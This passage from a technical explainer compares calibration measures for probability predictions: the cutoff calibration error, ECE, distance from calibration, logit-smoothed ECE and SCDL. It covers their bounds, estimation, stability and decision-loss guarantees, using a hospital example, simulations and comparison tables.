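Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise, the cutoff calibration error. It is the largest net error over any interval I of predictions:

$$\text{Cutoff}(f)=\sup_{I}\;\Bigl|\,E\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\in I\}\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

The symbol **1** is 1 for predictions inside the interval and 0 for all others. For the hospital, any interval that contains 0.80 but not 0.02 has the largest error. It has 200 more expected events than observed events among 10,000 patients, so the cutoff error is 200/10,000 = 0.02. On the cumulative plot described earlier, the cutoff error is the vertical distance between the line's highest and lowest points.

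The three measures are related by

$$\frac{\text{dCE}^2}{9}\;\le\;\text{Cutoff}\;\le\;\text{ECE}, \qquad \text{dCE}\le\text{ECE}.$$

A low ECE therefore guarantees that the other two are low, but the reverse is not true. The last row of the table shows a model that makes 100 different predictions equally often. The predictions are evenly spaced from 0.10 to 0.90 and alternate between ten percentage points too low and ten too high.

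| Predictor | ECE | Cutoff error | Distance from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.009 to 0.020 |
| 0.5 for both a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.499 for a, 0.501 for b | 0.499 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| Alternating errors of ten points | 0.100 | 0.001 | at most 0.004 |

The hospital's range comes from another inequality by Rossellini and colleagues. If distinct predictions are at least b apart, the distance is at least b/(1 + b) times the ECE. The measures can therefore differ widely only when some of a model's distinct predictions are close together.

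A user who could apply the best monotone remapping of the predictions, one that either keeps their order or reverses it throughout, would avoid a loss of at most twice the cutoff error. An order-preserving remapping only moves the threshold, so it changes the decision in a single interval, and the user gains at most the net error in that interval. An order-reversing remapping can change the decision in two intervals, which is why the bound is doubled.

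Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to monotone remappings by pointing out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. In the alternating model, the restriction rules out every remapping that would help at a threshold of 0.5. The best of these reduces the loss by 0.006 per case by treating neighbouring predictions in opposite ways.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that the restriction catches only a general upward or downward bias and ignores overconfidence and underconfidence. This seems overstated, because the earlier overconfident classifier, whose predictions of 90% and 10% should have been 75% and 25%, has a cutoff error of 0.075, half its ECE. For a user with a threshold of 0.8, an order-preserving remapping corrects the decision. The cutoff error mainly misses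 errors that change sign repeatedly along the scale.

The cutoff error is easier to estimate than the ECE. With 95% confidence, the value computed from n cases is within 22.4/√n of the true value for any data distribution. This worst-case limit is weak, allowing an error of 0.22 with 10,000 cases, but the typical error is much smaller. But like the ECE, the cutoff error jumps in the two-point example, from 0 to 0.25.

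### A simulation with all three measures

Rossellini and colleagues also compared the measures in a simulation where they knew the true probabilities. They drew X evenly between 0 and 1 and gave the event the probability

$$\alpha(1-2X)^2+(1-\alpha)X.$$

This is a rising straight line when α is 0, and a parabola that is high at both ends and zero in the middle when α is 1. In each of 100 runs, they drew a new α between 0 and 1, simulated 500 cases, and fitted a logistic regression. The regression's S-shaped curve can only rise or only fall, so it fits worse as α grows. They then calculated the avoidable loss at a threshold of 0.35, once against all remappings and once against only monotone ones.

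Runs with a low ECE or a low cutoff error had a low avoidable loss. The relation between distance from calibration and avoidable loss was noisy and sometimes negligible, and some runs with a small distance had a large avoidable loss. These results support the theory, but only for one threshold and one family of curves. The researchers calculated all three measures from the true probabilities, so the simulation doesn't show how well anyone could estimate them from 500 cases.

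### Does the discontinuity matter in practice?

*How Flawed Is ECE?* questions whether the ECE's discontinuity affects real models. It proves that, for a finite set of cases, the ECE can jump only at a model that gives the same prediction to cases with different true probabilities. At a model where the ECE jumps, it is lower than at nearby models, as in the two-point example. Almost any small random change to the predictions breaks such ties. With continuous data, however, the ECE can jump even without groups of tied predictions.

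The paper uses this to build a smoothed version, logit-smoothed ECE, which adds random noise to the log-odds of each prediction before comparing predictions with frequencies. The noise blends together cases with similar predictions, and the smoothed error changes continuously with the model. In a test with 1,000 cases from the two-point example, it stayed near zero unless the noise was very large, while the binned ECE rose and fell with the number of bins.

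The researchers then compared binned ECE with the smoothed version on real image classifiers, using three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and six kinds of network on ImageNet. They used 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 bins, and varied the noise to match. The binned ECE barely changed, and the smoothed version followed it closely. On the CIFAR data, the same network ranked as the best calibrated at every setting. The researchers conclude that the theoretical flaws may not matter for real models, but acknowledge that the test was not comprehensive.

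That conclusion is reasonable for models like these, but the test was easy. With a single bin, the ECE is just the overall bias. If it is nearly the same with 100 bins, most of the errors must be in the same direction, so the choice of bins hardly matters. The difficult cases are models already corrected for overall bias, such as the temperature-scaled networks in Lu and colleagues' test, whose ranking depended on the number of bins. The agreement between the two measures also doesn't show that either is close to the true ECE, since both average over neighbouring predictions.

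Later results support the practical defence, with similar limits. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel of an image, found that going from 20 to 50 bins changed the ECE only slightly for most correction methods and left their ranking stable. The average calibration error, which weights all occupied bins equally, was more sensitive to the number of bins. But all the bin numbers tested for the ECE were even, so the comparison could not have shown a difference between even and odd numbers of bins.

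There is also a theoretical reason the problem may be rare. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) shows that if the observed frequency changes continuously with the prediction, a stable measure called the smooth calibration error also puts an upper limit on the ECE. The two-point example doesn't meet this condition, because the frequency jumps from 0 to 1 between predictions of 0.499 and 0.501, but real calibration curves are seldom that steep.

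### Rounding before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues show that no measure can both guarantee a low avoidable loss for everyone who acts on the exact predictions and be estimated reliably from a sample. If all the predictions in a sample differ, a remapping chosen in hindsight can turn each one into its outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated model appears to have a large avoidable loss, however many cases the sample has.

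They solve this problem by changing how people use the predictions. If a user rounds each prediction to a coarse grid and then acts on the rounded value, many cases share each value, so the sample frequencies become meaningful. A binned ECE computed from the rounded predictions then gives a guarantee. In the bin with predictions of 0.64 and 0.76, a user who read both as 0.70 would act on all 100 cases at a threshold of 0.6. This is the best decision for the bin as a whole, since the event happens in 70% of the cases.

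Bairaktari and colleagues also introduce a measure designed for this rule, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL). It randomly rounds each prediction up or down to a multiple of 1/m, so that the average stays the same, and then approximates the largest avoidable loss over all decisions. The number m is a power of two, chosen to make the rounding error and the calibration error about equal. A user who rounds in the same way loses at most four times the SCDL.

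In experiments based on the simulation above, SCDL had the smallest estimation variance in most settings. SCDL, ECE and the cutoff error all tracked the avoidable loss well when the best remapping was monotone. When it was not, SCDL still tracked the loss, but the cutoff error no longer did.

| Measure | Stable under small changes | Error when estimated from n cases | Guarantee on avoidable loss |
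|---|---|---|---|
| True ECE | no | no general guarantee | against any remapping |
| Distance from calibration | yes | only a range, even with unlimited data | none |
| Cutoff error | no | shrinks like 1/√n | against monotone remappings |
| Binned ECE | no | shrinks like 1/∛n | against any remapping, if the user rounds |
| SCDL | yes | shrinks almost like 1/√n | against any remapping, if the user rounds |

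In 2025, Gopalan and Hu wrote that no known measure combined a decision guarantee, easy estimation, stability and an extension to several classes. SCDL has the first three, for a single event. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* proposes another measure, rankECE, and describes it as easy to estimate and useful for decisions. The impossibility result also applies to rankECE, so its guarantee can't extend to every decision made on exact predictions.

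None of these measures solves the problem of the flagged patients. The formula gives the hospital an SCDL of about 0.019, almost the same as its ECE, because the 500 patients still have a weight of only 5%. The guaranteed bound is four times that value, or 0.076 per prediction. Dividing it by the 5% of patients who are flagged gives about 1.5 per patient acted on, which is more than the largest possible loss from any decision.

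When the threshold and the loss from each false alarm and miss are known, it is simpler to measure the total loss directly. This means adding up the losses on held-out cases at the planned threshold and comparing the total with those at a few other cutoffs. For the hospital at t = 0.5, the total is 245 if it acts on everyone at 0.80 and 195 if it acts on nobody. The general measures are more useful when a model has many users with different thresholds and losses.
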